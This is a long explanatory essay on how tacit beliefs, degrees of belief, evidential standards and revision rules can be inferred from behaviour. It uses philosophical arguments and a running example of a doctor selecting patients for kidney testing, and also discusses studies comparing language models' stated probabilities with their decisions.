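# Inferring Tacit Epistemic Commitments from Behaviour

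## What a tacit epistemic commitment is

An epistemic commitment is something that an agent, whether a person or an artificial system, treats as true, as probable or as good evidence when forming beliefs and making decisions. A commitment is tacit when it shows in what the agent does but the agent cannot state it when asked. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to infer such commitments from behaviour, mostly because people asked to explain a decision leave things out or give reasons that played no part in it.

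Philosophers often use "commitment" for an obligation. Tebben, in *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is*, holds that someone committed to a claim must reason as if it were true and may not reason as if it were false, and treats this as a different state from believing the claim. Philosophers also describe a person as committed to whatever follows from her beliefs, whether or not she has noticed. For inference from behaviour, the relevant sense of commitment is how someone actually reasons and acts, which can be foolish and can conflict with her other beliefs. A passenger who always avoids row 13 treats the row as unlucky, even if she would laugh at the idea.

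"Cannot state" can mean that the holder cannot put the commitment into words but an observer can (the weak reading), or that nobody can (the strong reading). The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) sets out the difficulty behind this: tacit knowledge must have some content that the person knows, and spelling out that content threatens to make it explicit. The weak reading avoids the problem because an observer can write down what the passenger is going by, and she may be no better able to say it than before. Inferring commitments from behaviour relies on the weak reading.

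### Four kinds of commitment

The simplest kind is a belief, something the agent treats as true. Take a woman who has lived for twenty years in a house where one stair is slightly higher than the others. She lifts her foot a little more at that stair, in the dark, with a tray in her hands. Ask her whether the stairs are even and she says yes. (One can doubt that a state so close to a habit of the legs is a belief at all, and the philosopher Stephen Stich coined the word "subdoxastic" for states that carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs.)

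A degree of belief is how confident an agent is in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Imagine a commuter who, on most mornings, waits about nine minutes for the bus, then gives up and walks to work. By then her confidence that the bus will come soon has dropped below the level at which waiting is worthwhile, though she could not say what that level is.

A standard of evidence is what an agent counts as a reason for a claim, and how much weight the agent gives that reason. For example, a father can tell whether his son is ill or just wants a day off school. He judges this by whether the boy has stopped quarrelling with his sister, but he has never noticed that he does so. If you ask how he knows, he says he can just tell.

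The fourth kind is a rule for how an agent revises an existing opinion in response to new information. For example, a man gives up on a new restaurant after one bad meal but keeps going to an old favourite after three. He has a policy about how much disappointment it takes to change his mind, though he has never thought of it as a policy.

The philosopher Isaac Levi formalised part of this division. He splits an inquirer's state into what she fully believes and a "confirmational commitment", a function *C*: *K* → *B*. For each body of full belief *K* she might come to have, the function gives the probability judgments *B* she would then be committed to. She does not now have most of those bodies of belief, which is why an observer can learn so little about a rule from a single decision. To learn what the man would do after a fourth bad meal, an observer has to see what he does after he has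 had one.

Levi's function also covers standards of evidence, since the weight of a fact is the difference between the probabilities with and without it. There is still good reason to distinguish these standards from rules for revising beliefs. A doctor might give a laboratory result its full weight when it is already in the file, but much less when it arrives after she has made up her mind. Someone who compared her decisions on many complete files would learn how much weight she gives the result, but not that she discounts it when it arrives late.

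### How articulation fails

Sometimes the holder is aware of the state but lacks words for it. Family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs) in Britain, talk of a "gut feeling" that a patient may have cancer. In *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 GPs in Oxfordshire, who often struggled to say what these feelings were. The feelings do seem to carry information. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling (odds ratio 4.24, 95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94).

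That figure needs some care. The four studies disagreed a good deal with one another. In one of them, from Norway, doctors investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a feeling about and 30.6% of the rest, so part of the gap could come from looking harder. But many of the Oxfordshire doctors told Friedemann Smith and colleagues that talking a case over with a colleague brought out the particular features that had bothered them. This suggests that the knowledge was there and the words were missing. (It could also mean that two doctors together are good at inventing a reason, which would be a different failure.)

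In other cases the holder has no access to the state at all. The stock example is people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, who are supposed to sort accurately without knowing how they do it. The paper *tacit knowledge* gives two reasons to doubt this story. The sorters had to judge at a glance because handling the chick changed the visual cue they needed, and many of them learned from diagrams that they later stopped needing. So an expert who cannot say today what she goes by might have been able to say it as a trainee.

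A third possibility is that the holder gives a wrong account of the commitment. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) compared what GPs in Plymouth said about prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs with the factors that statistically influenced their decisions on 130 imaginary patients. Of 34 doctors, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a detectable effect in that direction for only 7 of 33. Some effects may have been too small to detect, but similar gaps appeared for high blood pressure and diseased arteries. By contrast, in *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients*, a study of the same kind of prescribing, the doctors had good insight into their own strategies. Most of them used only two or three of the eight pieces of information available,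 and such a simple policy may be easier to describe.

Finally, the holder may have nothing definite to report. A man asked how likely his cousin is to remarry may say 40%, though he had no view until he was asked and would have said 60% if the question had been worded differently. Some language models may also lack a definite view. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried to predict models' answers to differently worded questions about a case from a single inferred degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. A weaker model might have no definite degree of belief, or it might have one that its answers reflect noisily.

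This last failure is the most awkward for an investigator, because a statistical method will usually return a number even when there is no definite commitment to find. In the other cases, where the holder lacks words, lacks access or gives a wrong account, the commitment still exists.

### The doctor and the model

Suppose a family doctor has to decide which of her patients to test for chronic kidney disease. The disease often causes no symptoms until late, so she can't wait for patients to report them. She knows each patient's age, blood pressure, weight, current medicines and so on. She makes the same choice for similar patients, and the patients she tests turn out to have the disease far more often than those she doesn't. When asked how she chooses, she says that you get a feel for it.

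She could have all four kinds of commitment. She may believe that one man's tablets explain his swollen ankles. She has some degree of confidence that he has kidney disease. She gives his blood pressure a certain weight relative to his age. If a borderline result comes back, she has some way of deciding whether to worry more or let it go.

A doctor's decisions depend on what she wants as well as what she believes. If she orders a test for a disease when a colleague would not, she may think the disease is more likely than he does, or she may be more concerned about missing a case. A revealed belief is therefore the belief that best explains an agent's choices, *given assumptions about what the agent wants*. A stated belief is what the agent says it believes, including any probability it reports.

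One can also do the reverse and infer wants from choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or avoiding harm. They gave the dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 language models and inferred from the choices how much each prioritised each value. Everyone saw the same information about the patient, which helps, but they may have drawn different conclusions from it. A physician who would hold a psychiatric patient against his will may care more about safety than about freedom, or may just think he is more likely to come to harm.

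Smolin and Wilder gave a language model the same task as the doctor, deciding which patients to test, using records from a US national health survey. When asked for its reasons, the model produces a fluent explanation. Unlike the doctor, it seldom struggles to give one, so it is harder to notice when it has failed to articulate its reasons.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test for tacit commitments. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a given condition and, separately, for a decision about that patient. If the stated probability captured all the relevant information the model had, also knowing the decision should not help anyone guess the true diagnosis. It did help, though only a little for the strongest models, so the decisions carried information that the stated probabilities left out. In the paper's words,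 such agents must "know more than they say". Some of the gap could be due to rounding, since a model that reports 30% for everything between 25% and 35% would also fail the test.

### What to know about language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train such systems in stages. During pre-training, the learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding some answers and penalising others. Nobody types in a rule about kidneys at any stage, so the rule can't be looked up in the code. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

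A model's context window is the text it can take into account at a given moment. This includes the instructions, the question and whatever the model has written so far. From that text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the random draw sampling.

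Because of the sampling, the same question can get different answers, so investigators ask it many times. Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to each model ten times, and 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. But a model that recommends the kidney test in seven runs out of ten does not necessarily give the patient a 70% chance of having the disease. A model could recommend the test every time for a patient whose chance it puts at 20%, because the test is cheap and the disease is serious.

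Investigators can also start over with a language model, which they cannot do with a person. A fresh context window contains none of the earlier exchange and the weights are unchanged, so an earlier answer cannot affect the next one. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate windows for this reason. Once the doctor has said "30%", however, she may order the test, or not, to stay consistent with her own number.

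An instance is a model together with the text in its context window. Two instances of the same model can behave as if different things were true, because one context window contains a fact that the other lacks. So anyone who attributes a belief has to say whether it belongs to the model or to the instance.

A model's activations provide another kind of evidence. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer of the network as it processes text. Beckmann and Butlin describe them as positions in a space with many dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text. Researchers who have the model's weights can record all its activations, whereas nobody has a comparable record of the doctor's brain. But many companies keep their models' weights private, so outside researchers have only the models' answers.

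### The order of work

Frank Ramsey worked out how to infer a person's beliefs from her choices. William Ramsey, with Stich and Joseph Garon, asked whether neural networks have separable beliefs.

To find out what the doctor is relying on, an investigator must first decide what kind of state to look for, since a belief and a perceptual knack require different evidence. The investigator must then separate rival attributions. If the doctor mostly tests older patients, she might be relying on their age or on the long list of medicines they tend to take. The two accounts predict the same decisions until she meets an eighty-year-old who takes no medicines, or a young man who takes ten.

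Measurement makes sense once an investigator has distinguished the rival explanations. He can then infer a degree of belief from choices, or estimate how much weight a doctor gives each piece of information from her verdicts on many patients, which psychologists call policy capturing. He needs those results before he can check the doctor's account of herself or a model's outputs about itself. With a model, he may also be able to examine the activations. He also has to find out whether there was anything stable to measure. If rewording the question changes the decision, or the same page gets a different verdict a month later for no reason he can find, his precise estimate may not correspond to any real commitment.

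## Deciding what kind of state to attribute

Any English speaker can tell that "The dog are asleep" is wrong, and can judge thousands of new sentences just as easily, but very few can say what rules they are using. Noam Chomsky and the linguists who followed him explain this ability by supposing that speakers unconsciously apply grammatical principles stored in their heads. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, describe this as the most common way of explaining a capacity in cognitive science. The scientist supposes that an internal store of principles guides what a person does, whether or not she can state them.

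The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an early account of the strategy in 1968. In his example, a little man lives in your head and keeps a library. When you decide to tie your shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labelled with that instruction, and some machinery moves your hand. He does the same for each instruction until he reaches the word "end".

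The little man seems to need a mind of his own, so positing him would explain nothing. Fodor replaced him with simpler little men, each with fewer jobs, and then replaced each of those in turn. The process stops at instructions so elementary that the nervous system can carry them out directly, with no understanding required.

The doctor who picks out patients for a kidney test might have a store of principles like this. But calling her principles tacit leaves open what kind of state they are. They could be beliefs that she has trouble expressing, or more like the processes that let her see how far away a chair is.

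### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that we ordinarily expect two things of a belief, the first of which is access to consciousness. If you ask a normal, cooperative adult about something she believes, she will generally tell you that she believes it. If she is paralysed or wants to mislead you, the question will still generally bring the belief to mind. Stich makes an exception for beliefs that some mental mechanism actively blocks, as psychoanalysts suppose can happen. He thinks we would be much more reluctant to accept a whole class of beliefs that are by nature inaccessible to consciousness.

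Vision gives a clear example of a state without access. Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the mismatch between the two patterns, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer.

We also expect beliefs to be inferentially integrated. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones, and people can arrive at it by many routes, such as reading it, hearing it from a friend or working it out. A subdoxastic state contributes to only a narrow range of conclusions. For example, the state that registers the mismatch between the eyes leads to beliefs about depth and very little else, and reading about optics won't produce it.

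Stich requires integration as well as access because of an experiment by Eckhard Hess. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some might have spotted the difference if he had asked about her eyes, so the information was not wholly inaccessible. But if a man had noticed that her earlobes were also bigger, he would not have combined this with the information about her pupils to conclude that several of her features were enlarged. The information about her pupils affected how attractive he found her, but he could not use it to draw other conclusions.

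In Stich's most telling case, English speakers have a certain rule, *r*, stored in whatever part of the mind handles language. One of them is a linguist whose research has convinced her that if *r* is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believed that *r* is a rule of English, she would probably conclude that he is mistaken. She doesn't draw that conclusion, because the stored rule does not affect her opinions about Chomsky. She could even write an article denying that English has the rule while following it in every sentence. By Stich's criteria she would not be contradicting herself, because the stored rule is not a belief.

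An investigator could try something similar on the doctor. Suppose swollen ankles make her more likely to order the test, and he tells her that a new blood-pressure tablet makes healthy people's ankles swell. If she believes that swollen ankles are a sign of kidney trouble, she now has a reason to discount them in patients who take the tablet. If she accepts what he says but still reacts to their ankles as before, the state behind her reaction looks subdoxastic. He would need to try several such facts, because people often fail to draw inferences from things they believe.

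Gilbert Harman had defended a view that would eliminate the distinction. We use cues such as overlapping surfaces to judge how far away things are, and Harman thought it natural to call this inference. He traced the inference back to the stimulation of the retina. He also held that a person believes whatever she uses as a premise in an inference. It follows that retinal stimulations are beliefs.

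Stich accepts that inference may well go that deep, though he regards this as a matter for experiment. He rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. He also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe. She can hardly believe that her retinal nerve is firing in a certain pattern, since most people know nothing about the retinal nerve. Harman replied that the stimulations represent things in a non-linguistic way, which may be impossible to put into words. Stich takes this as a concession, because the states Harman can't find words for are the ones Stich calls subdoxastic.

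Even if we used "belief" as broadly as Harman wants, we would need another word for the states that people can report and reason with freely, and an investigator has good reason to want one. If the doctor has a belief about ankles, it should affect what she tells students, how she reads a journal and whether she worries about her own feet, whereas a subdoxastic state would affect only her decisions about whom to test.

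The line may not be as sharp as Stich suggests. Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that ordinary beliefs often fail to combine. Many people asked for a four-letter English word ending in "eny" will be stuck, though all of them can spell "deny". Meanwhile, some states that are never put into words are well integrated. In the 2006 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer used what he knew of Nadal's speed and his own shots to set up a point against Rafael Nadal over several strokes, too quickly to deliberate. We would have hardly any beliefs if each had to combine with every other, but if a belief only has to combine with a good number of others, Federer's unspoken grasp of the rally would count as one.

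This seems right, and it makes integration a matter of degree. Marley-Payne agrees with Stich that the grammatical rule is largely isolated. The doctor's sensitivity to ankles may be partly integrated, so it is useful to find out how widely she uses it.

### Which theories can be true or false

Philosophers have argued hardest about tacit theories when discussing folk psychology, which is roughly our everyday way of predicting and explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. For example, someone in a bar who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. Almost everyone agrees with that sentence, and any number of others like it, as soon as they hear it.

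Stich and Ravenscroft noticed that philosophers were using "folk psychology" for very different things. On internal readings, it is the information in our heads that lets us predict what people will do. On external readings, it is either the collection of truisms that people readily accept or a tidy theory from which those truisms follow. A theorist can write down such a theory without claiming that anyone's brain contains anything like it, and the theory may use concepts that ordinary people would not recognise.

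We probably don't have the truisms themselves in our heads. There are too many of them, since anyone who accepts the sentence about beer would accept endless variations on it. They also leave too much out, because a full explanation of how we predict each other would almost certainly need principles that nobody can state or even recognise.

The difference matters for eliminativism, the view that beliefs, like witches, do not exist because the folk theory that posits them is badly false. A theory can be false only if it makes claims. An external theory always does, but the same truisms may follow from several equally simple theories, and then it is unclear which one the eliminativist is attacking.

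An internal theory may make no claims at all. The little man could have two books, one containing statements of fact and the other containing instructions for using them. But he might have only the instructions, which can work well or badly but which it makes no obvious sense to call true. Stich and Ravenscroft admit that instructions might still presuppose something false. The same problem arises if the information is spread through a neural network so that there is no single well-motivated translation into sentences. William Ramsey, Stich and Garon used networks of that kind to argue against the existence of beliefs.

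It is also possible that we have no store of information about minds. According to simulation theory, we predict other people's behaviour by imagining ourselves in their position and letting our own decision-making run. Stich and Ravenscroft doubt simulation theory, but they point out that there would still be an external theory even if it were correct. People would still agree with the sentence about beer, and someone could still write down a theory that implies it.

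The doctor may be following an instruction, such as "if the ankles are swollen and the patient is over seventy, order the test", rather than acting on a belief that most patients like this have kidney disease. An investigator who watches her can write down a claim that would justify what she does and check it against the patients' results. If the claim is false, he has learned that her way of choosing patients is unjustified, but not that she holds a false belief. She may never have held any view on the matter, and may have picked up the habit from the doctor who trained her.

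### Whether an implicit theory has to be in the head

Frank Jackson told Stich, in conversation in Sydney, that he did not think of folk psychology as something in the head. This surprised Stich, and in 2005 he and Kelby Mason began writing to Jackson to find out what he meant. The three published their letters in *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, and are unusually frank in them about how badly they misunderstood each other.

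Part of the disagreement disappeared quickly. For Jackson, a theory is a way things might be. The theory that unsupported bodies fall is about bodies and isn't in anyone's head, but whatever makes it true that a person *holds* the theory is in her head. Similarly, when a woman hears a sound on her left, she believes that it is on her left. Her brain works this out from a mismatch between the sound waves at her two ears, but she has no belief about sound waves. Jackson wants "implicit theory" to cover what the person herself takes to be so, not the information her brain uses to reach that belief.

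Mason and Stich then considered Stich's grandmother, who spoke perfectly good English but could never have mastered the technical notions that linguists need to write out a full grammar of it. If one such grammar fits all her judgments about sentences, many others will fit them equally well. Does she have all of them implicitly? Linguists in Chomsky's tradition say that at most one is correct, the one represented in her mind that causes her judgments. Asking her about more sentences isn't enough to find it, so they also have to look at reaction times, how children learn to speak, people with damaged language abilities, and other languages.

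Jackson answered with the example of a child who can recognise circles. She can say whether any given shape is a circle and, if it isn't, point to the bump that spoils it, but she can't define a circle. Mathematicians can define it in several ways, for instance by the equal distance of every point from the centre or by the greatest area for a given perimeter. Her brain may rely on something close to one of these definitions and nothing like the others. But the definitions all describe one shape, and Jackson says she implicitly grasps that shape. He thinks the grandmother likewise knows a single pattern in English sentences, which the rival grammars describe in different ways.

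Jackson holds that sorting cases correctly is not enough to show that someone has an implicit theory. He imagines a logic student who can always tell a properly formed formula from a defective one, but only by watching the tutor's face, without realising that he does so. The student has no implicit theory of formulas, because he has no idea why a particular formula is defective. Mason and Stich objected that this requirement asks too much of ordinary speakers, who know that "The the the in loud a a" is not English but have no idea what to say if asked why. Jackson suggested that speakers could always "fix" the string by putting it in quotation marks and adding that it is not well formed in English. Mason and Stich found this far too easy to be of any use, and they seem to be right.

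Mason and Stich also pressed Jackson on the word "pattern". He eventually said that any finite set of things, however random, exemplifies some pattern. They replied that we then learn nothing from being told that someone's classifications fit a pattern, since any classifications would. Jackson thought this missed the point, because what matters is which pattern a person has in mind. By the last letters, Mason and Stich still found his view almost impossible to understand. Jackson said he had only wanted a name for cases in which people hold a theory they can't put into words.

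That modest claim still holds after the exchange, and the child with the circles is a good example of it. But if an investigator has only the doctor's decisions, some rule will fit the last hundred of them whatever she was doing, so he has to see whether it also holds for patients she has not yet met. Like Clever Hans, the doctor may also be responding to someone else's cues, such as the nurse's worried look when she brings in certain patients. If the doctor's knack disappears in the weeks when the nurse is away, she had no implicit theory of kidney disease.

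Her decisions can show what she treats as a sign of risk, but they show much less about how she gets from those signs to a decision. The grandmother's judgments were similarly limited as evidence about her grammar. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed a test for cases like this that examines the causes of a person's decisions or judgments as well as their content.

### When words and conduct conflict

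So far the doctor has had nothing to say about her method, but the choice of state becomes harder when people sincerely say one thing and act as if they believed another. Marley-Payne discusses an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a driver named Ben hears that the bridge on his way to work will be closed. Ben thinks to himself that he'll have to go the long way round, and he would tell anyone who asked. Then he sets off towards the bridge without leaving any extra time. Does he believe that the bridge is closed?

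Tamar Gendler would say that he does. For her, beliefs change as soon as the evidence changes, and what Ben would say about the bridge did change at once. She calls the more habitual state that sends him the old way an "alief". In her best-known example, a visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believes that it will hold her, but trembles because of an alief.

Marley-Payne doubts that speed of revision separates the two. A student may need to read a proof several times before he accepts that some infinities are larger than others, yet what he comes to accept is surely a belief. Conversely, the visitor might stop trembling if she jumped up and down and saw that the glass held, and Ben will lose his habit after a few wasted mornings. Considered opinion is also not always the better guide to the evidence. Marley-Payne cites an experiment by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine in which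 basketball experts predicted results less accurately when they had to analyse their reasons first.

He prefers to count any state as a belief if it guides action and is sophisticated enough. Ben's unspoken state might qualify as a belief. On his way out, Ben may pick up the clothes he wants cleaned, although the dry cleaner's is only on the old route. A mere habit of turning left at the lights would not make him do that. But Ben could also have put the clothes in the car out of habit, so the investigator would want to see what he does with a new errand.

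Interpretationists hold that an agent has a belief if attributing it to her, along with suitable desires, predicts her behaviour well enough. Daniel Dennett's work is the usual starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes his idea that we understand other minds by taking a particular stance towards a system, such as another human being. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Speech is behaviour too, so an interpretationist has no special reason to favour what Ben says over the rest of what he does. She looks for the set of beliefs and desires that best predicts all his behaviour, including what he tells his colleagues and whether he swears when he sees the barrier.

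We can sometimes predict behaviour well without attributing beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who predicts that a driver will stop at a red light. As Daniel Hutto has argued, he probably just knows that most drivers stop at red lights, rather than reasoning that she wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest. To justify attributing a belief, an interpretationist should look for predictions that the simple generalisation doesn't supply. "She tests older patients" is enough to predict the doctor's next decision. But if she believes that age raises the risk, she should also be surprised when an old man's kidneys turn out to be healthy, and ask about her own father's blood tests.

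Interpretationism is easy to apply to a language model because it requires only behavioural evidence. Researchers who can examine a model's activations have proposed stricter standards for its internal representations. Stich's requirement of access to consciousness is much harder to apply, since there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is conscious of anything.

Schwitzgebel takes a dispositional approach, on which believing something means being disposed to speak, act and react in ways that fit it. Most people who believe that a bridge is closed have nearly all of these dispositions. Ben has some and lacks others, so Schwitzgebel describes him as in a state of "in-between belief", with no further fact about what he *really* believes. This is different from being unsure. A man who thought it fifty-fifty that the bridge was closed would say so, and might check the traffic news before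 he left, whereas Ben will say flatly that it is closed.

Keith Frankish, in a commentary on Marley-Payne, prefers to say that such people have two beliefs. He discusses another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that there are no racial differences, but who expects less of her black students and gives them lower marks. Frankish says that either belief can affect both her speech and her actions. Her egalitarian belief may lead her to campaign for fairer marking, and her bias may slip out in a remark that some student isn't very bright. He distinguishes the beliefs by how they operate. The egalitarian belief is reflective, affecting her only when she calls it to mind, while the other works by default. Frankish thinks this distinction has practical value, since rational argument is more likely to change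 a reflective belief.

Marley-Payne replies that two kinds are not enough, because snap judgments, mental images and considered statements can all conflict with each other. He suggests that people believe things relative to a task. Relative to answering questions, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, but relative to driving, he believes that it is open. This is an attractive way to describe the gap that Yamin and colleagues found between language models' decisions and their stated probabilities. A model could have one belief for deciding and a slightly different one for reporting. But an investigator could explain away any inconsistency by inventing another task. Before attributing a separate belief for one type of decision, he should have to show that the belief holds steady across many decisions of that type.

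### The options applied to the doctor

Suppose now that the doctor sincerely tells the investigator that age by itself is no reason to test anyone. Yet when two patients' records differ only in age, she tends to test the older one. The table gives the main ways to describe the state behind those decisions.

| What the investigator attributes | What he claims about the doctor | What would refute it |
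|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief, by Stich's criteria | She believes that age raises the risk, and she can report this and reason from it unless something blocks her | She goes on denying it when nothing gives her a reason to hide it, and she never uses it outside these decisions |
| Subdoxastic state | Something in her registers age and pushes her towards the test, and it does little else | Her response to age shifts as soon as she learns a relevant fact, or it turns up in quite different decisions |
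| Theory in the head | She has stored principles about age and kidney disease, and they cause her decisions | The pattern of her errors or hesitations points to different principles, or to instructions that make no claims |
| Theory on paper | Her decisions follow from a simple set of principles in which age counts | The principles give the wrong answer for new patients |
| Implicit theory, in Jackson's sense | She takes older patients to be at greater risk but cannot put this into words | She is following something else, such as the nurse's expression |
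| Belief, as interpretationists understand it | Attributing the belief that age raises the risk, with suitable desires, predicts what she does and says well enough | The attribution predicts poorly once she faces new kinds of decision |
| In-between belief | Her dispositions are mixed, so she neither quite believes nor quite disbelieves that age matters | Apart from one stock remark, everything she says, does and feels points the same way |
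| Alief | She believes that age is no reason to test, and a habitual response works against that belief | The response disappears the day she reads a convincing study |

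## Separating rival commitments that predict the same behaviour

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. One book is old-fashioned and relies heavily on Latin, and the other is modern and streamlined, but they allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* what every boy says, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each set *guides* only the half of the boys who learned it and use it.

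Quine held that a rule can guide someone only if she knows it and can state it, whereas Chomsky thinks that tacit rules guide every native speaker. Quine replied by asking what evidence could show that a speaker unconsciously follows one of two grammars that allow the same sentences. If the claim means anything, he argued, she must differ from speakers who follow the other grammar in some observable way besides which sentences she accepts.

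The investigator who is watching the doctor has the same problem when two accounts of her commitments fit every decision she has made. It is also easy to produce more accounts that fit. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. When she has to work out 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her this is a mistake, because in the past she always used "plus" for a different operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

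*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus, and the sceptic could have chosen any other cut-off above the numbers she has used. Kripke argues that even if she was always disposed to answer 125, this doesn't settle which rule she was following. Her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, we don't conclude that she is following some other rule perfectly.

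Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". An investigator does not have to answer that question, and only needs to choose between the rules that somebody has a reason to propose. For example, he might have a reason to think that a doctor treats patients over ninety differently, and he can check that. He can ignore the possibility that she will switch to a new policy at her ten-thousandth patient, because he has no reason to expect it.

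### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans invented a very small language and used it to find the kind of evidence that Quine had asked for. Wright (1986) explains the idea in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* before criticising it. The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

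One theory of the language lists a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other is compositional and has twenty-one axioms. Ten specify what the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and the last is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker who understands all hundred sentences fits both.

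Evans separated them by asking what causes her to understand each sentence. He took a disposition to be a real underlying state that produces the behaviour. If the list is the right account of her, she has a hundred such states. If the compositional theory is right, she has twenty, two of them help to explain her reaction to any given sentence, and each one is at work in ten sentences. His definition for a name runs roughly as follows:

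> A speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if and only if she has a disposition such that, for any predicate *P* and property *Q*, if she tacitly knows that *P* applies to exactly the things that are *Q* and hears *Pa*, she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is *Q*.

The definition for a predicate is the mirror image of this one.

These accounts predict different patterns of learning and forgetting. Suppose a speaker has heard the predicate *F* with several other names, and the name *a* with several other predicates, but has never heard *Fa*. If she has a state for each word, she should understand *Fa* the first time. If she has a separate state for each sentence, she would have to learn it from scratch. If a brain injury stops a speaker from understanding *Fa*, the compositional theory predicts that she will tend to lose the other sentences containing *F*, or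 those containing *a*, at the same time, while the theory that lists sentences separately gives no reason to expect this.

Martin Davies developed the idea into a general requirement, which Heal (1994) states in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*. For each separate proposition of a theory, the person must have a separate element inside her that helps to take her from her explicit starting points to her explicit conclusions. The causes must also have the same structure as the logic. If the theory uses one axiom to reach ten conclusions, a single state must be among the causes of all ten. Ten unconnected states could produce the same conclusions, but then the axiom would only be an observer's summary of them.

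Davies's requirement adds a prediction about revision. If our speaker has a single state for *F* and comes to think that *Fa* means that John is bearded, she should now take *Fb* to mean that Harry is bearded, although nobody has said anything to her about Harry.

Evans did not think these states were beliefs. According to Wright, he compared them with the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it, but she may also feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up a tolerance. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. A speaker's knowledge of what *F* means is similarly limited, because it only helps her understand sentences containing *F*. So the causal test can show which states a person has without showing that any of them is a belief in Stich's sense.

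### Using the test on the doctor

An investigator can write down the rival accounts and look for a case where they predict different decisions, which is the easiest way to choose between them. If a clinician might be deciding by her patients' age or by the number of medicines they take, an eighty-year-old who takes none is such a case. If the accounts predict the same decision in every case he can find, he has to change one thing she has learned and see which of her other decisions change.

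Suppose he gives the doctor an exercise in which each patient has one of five findings (swollen ankles, tiredness, itching, frothy urine or raised blood pressure) and one of four conditions (diabetes, gout, heart failure or arthritis). There are then twenty kinds of patient. One hypothesis is that she has picked up twenty separate habits, one for each kind. The other is that she has nine states, one for each finding and one for each condition, and combines two of them whenever she sees a patient. Both hypotheses fit her decisions about all twenty kinds.

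The investigator now shows her a series of diabetic patients with itching, nearly all of whom turn out to have healthy kidneys. He then asks her about all twenty kinds of patient again. If she has separate habits, only her decisions about diabetics with itching should change. If she has a state for itching, she should also become less inclined to test itching patients who have gout, heart failure or arthritis. If she has instead lost some confidence in diabetes as a warning sign, her decisions about the other four kinds of diabetic patient would change too.

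The remaining twelve kinds, which have neither itching nor diabetes, serve as a check. If she starts testing fewer of them too, she may have become more reluctant to order tests in general. That could be a change in what she wants rather than in what she believes, which is a problem when inferring beliefs from choices.

The same two hypotheses also make different predictions about learning and forgetting:

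| What happens | If she has twenty separate habits | If she has nine states that she combines |
|---|---|---|
| She sees diabetics with itching whose kidneys are healthy | She tests fewer patients of that kind and no other | She also tests fewer itching patients with other conditions, or fewer diabetics with other findings |
| She learns from diabetic patients alone that a new urine marker goes with kidney disease | The marker has no effect on her decisions about gout patients until she has seen some who have it | The marker affects her decisions about gout patients straight away |
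| She returns after ten years in a different job | She has forgotten scattered kinds of patient | She has forgotten what to make of a whole finding or a whole condition |

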